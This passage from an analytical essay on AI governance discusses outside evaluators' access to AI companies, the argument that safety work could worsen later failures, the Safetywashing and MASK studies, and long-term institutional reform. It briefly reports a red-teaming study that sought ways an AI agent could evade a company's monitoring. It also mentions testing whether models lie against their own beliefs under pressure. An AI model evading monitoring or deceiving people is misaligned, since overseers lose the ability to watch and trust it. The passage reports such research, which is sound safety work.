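Evaluators have gained deeper access since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of its employees, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) gives the clearest example of a result. Two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and found that the company had not been monitoring one type of training at all. OpenAI now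 monitors all such training for its most capable models.

That improves how a company manages risk, but the arrangement is fragile because a company under new management, or one rushing to keep up with competitors, could decline to renew an evaluator's access. The independent organisations in California's SB 813 might become more durable because a law recognises them, although the state has yet to show how much they will be able to demand.

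None of these institutions does much about dangers unrelated to AI. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic, but only the part that AI adds. The laws might have a wider effect through the agencies that receive the reports, which are the Office of Emergency Services in California and the emergency management agency in Illinois. Officials who learn to question an AI company about a technical failure might later be better at questioning a biotechnology company, but there is no evidence of this yet.

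### Could safety work make a later failure worse?

Earlier, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compared AI safety to the chalk that helps a doomed climber reach a fatal height. Cappelen and colleagues derive their conclusion from four premises:

1. AI will eventually fail badly.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
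4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide safety measures. The argument requires only that later failures be worse than earlier ones on average. It does not apply to every safety measure. For example, sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous in future, so the second and third premises are false in that case.

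Suppose the harm from an AI failure doubles every year, from 4 units in year two to 16 in year four. A measure that only postpones the first failure from year two to year four then makes it four times as bad. If the measure also has a chance q of preventing failure altogether, the expected harm is

16 × (1 − q)

This is below 4 only if q is more than 75%. So someone who answers Cappelen and colleagues by rejecting the first premise needs to be quite confident that safety measures will work permanently, not just for longer.

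Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails, for instance with shutdown powers. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some such measures are valuable, but warn that they could also change the timing of failures. In the example, a failure certain to come in year three does 8 units of harm. If it is equally likely to come in year two or year four, the average date is the same but the expected harm is 10. Greater uncertainty about the date raises expected harm because harm grows at an increasing rate the later the failure comes.

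People might also learn from failures. Using climbing as an analogy, Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This overlooks that AI developers could continue after a failure, whereas a fall ends the climb. If AI causes a harm of 4 in year two and 16 in year four, a measure that prevents only the earlier failure reduces the total harm from 20 to 16. Letting an early failure happen makes sense only if people respond to it by preventing a worse one.

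The events of 2026 suggest that small failures sometimes lead to better safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and Cappelen and colleagues only count an event as a failure if it kills 10,000 people, yet the attack led to new rules and closer monitoring. This supports incident reporting, which lets people learn from small failures before a large one. Frameworks are more open to the objection that they can reassure people without making a model much safer. Newsom raised a similar worry when he objected to SB 1047.

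Some safety research could have this effect by making AI more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of many language models a single capability score based on ordinary tests, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. Results on many of the safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, closely followed the capability score. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. Results on other safety tests did not follow this pattern, and on one that measured knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

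Their finding means that a safety test should measure something that does not improve automatically with capability. In 2025, Ren and several of the same researchers tried to build such a test, called MASK. It separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Companies still lack good tests for some abilities their frameworks mention, as OpenAI's reliance on indirect measures of independence showed.

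### Reforming government in general

The main alternative to building institutions for AI is making governments better at long-term planning. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, blame short-sighted policy partly on impatience and frequent elections, as Thorstad does. They add that officials know little about the distant effects of their decisions. Governments also cannot easily bind their successors, so voters have less reason to pay now for a benefit that a later government may cancel.

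John and MacAskill propose several remedies:

- **Research institutes inside government.** They would study long-term trends, choose their own subjects, and perhaps have the power to make legislators respond.
- **Futures assemblies.** Between 50 and 250 citizens, chosen at random and paid about as much as legislators, would advise the government on behalf of future people. Each would serve for about two years.
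- **Posterity impact statements.** Anyone proposing a law with important effects beyond the next few years would have to assess them, as many builders must already do for the environment.
- **A legislative house for future generations.** Harris, in *Summary*, an outline of the chapter, describes this as an upper house. John and MacAskill consider it their most tentative proposal.

There is some evidence that advisory bodies can influence policy. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. But it was not a futures assembly, and no government had set up a futures assembly when John and MacAskill wrote.

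The main advantage of these reforms is that they could help with many kinds of risk. A research institute with a wide mandate could study AI one year and crop diseases the next, and could turn to a new danger without new legislation. It is much less certain that the reforms would last. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, a US institute of this kind, in 1995, after it had produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff called its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

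Bodies that governments created specifically to consider the future have had mixed success too:

| Body | Years of operation |
|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 |
| Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future | Since 1993 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | 2008–2011, then a deputy post in another office |
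| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 |

These five bodies have operated for a combined 75 years or so, and three have closed or lost their independence. At that rate, about 4% per year, a new body would have roughly a 2% chance of lasting a century. Five well-known cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they give little reason to expect an advisory office to protect people for centuries.

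Some institutions have lasted far longer. In its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, mentions Iceland's parliament, founded in 930, and Al-Azhar University in Cairo, which dates from 970, but calls such cases rare. They are the survivors of a much larger group. People kept them going because they were useful to each generation, whereas an office that mainly helps people not yet born has no comparable group of living beneficiaries to support it.

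Dickens, who raised the possible exception for friendly AI, still preferred institutional reform, because an institution that cares about the long term can keep finding new ways to reduce risk. He estimated a one in three chance that additional work aimed explicitly at long-term risk does more good for its cost than additional work on near-term risk, and the same chance that institutional reform is the best way to do the long-term work.

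A commenter objected with figures close to Ord's, a one-in-six risk this century and another one-in-six risk over the rest of history. On those figures, cutting either risk by a tenth raises humanity's chance of surviving both by about 1.4 percentage points, so the near-term risk deserves priority if it is easier to reduce. Dickens replied with an example in which the risk is 10% this century and 90% afterwards, though he did not think those figures very likely. In that case, cutting the present risk by a tenth adds only 0.1 points, while cutting the later risk by a tenth adds 8.1. That larger gain also depends on the institution still existing when the later dangers arrive, and at a closure rate of 4% per year it would last 25 years on average.

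Reform can still help indirectly in the meantime. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) considers measures that reduce existential risk without targeting a particular technology. Better education could produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and better forecasting could give governments more warning of new dangers. The paper also mentions preventing war between great powers, as Ord does.

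Many of these aims already attract a lot of money and talent because they benefit people now, so an extra dollar may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney think long-term forecasting and health systems in poor countries are exceptions. They are much less sure about trying to improve values or political institutions permanently. People have attempted that for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and there is no clear mechanism that would make an improvement last. Extinction, by contrast, is permanent, so preventing it this century can matter long after the institution that prevented it has closed, provided humanity also survives later dangers.

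Building AI institutions makes more sense than general reform if the danger from AI is close. Founders Pledge argues that donors should support reforms with quick results if a catastrophe could come soon, and broader improvements if the risk is lower and more persistent. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, for example, an evaluator already inside an AI company might find a fault in time, but a futures assembly created in 2030 could do little. If superintelligence is still decades away, general reform has longer to work, but it also has to survive many more elections. Founders Pledge also warns that long-term policy could become harder to pass if voters came to associate it with one political party.
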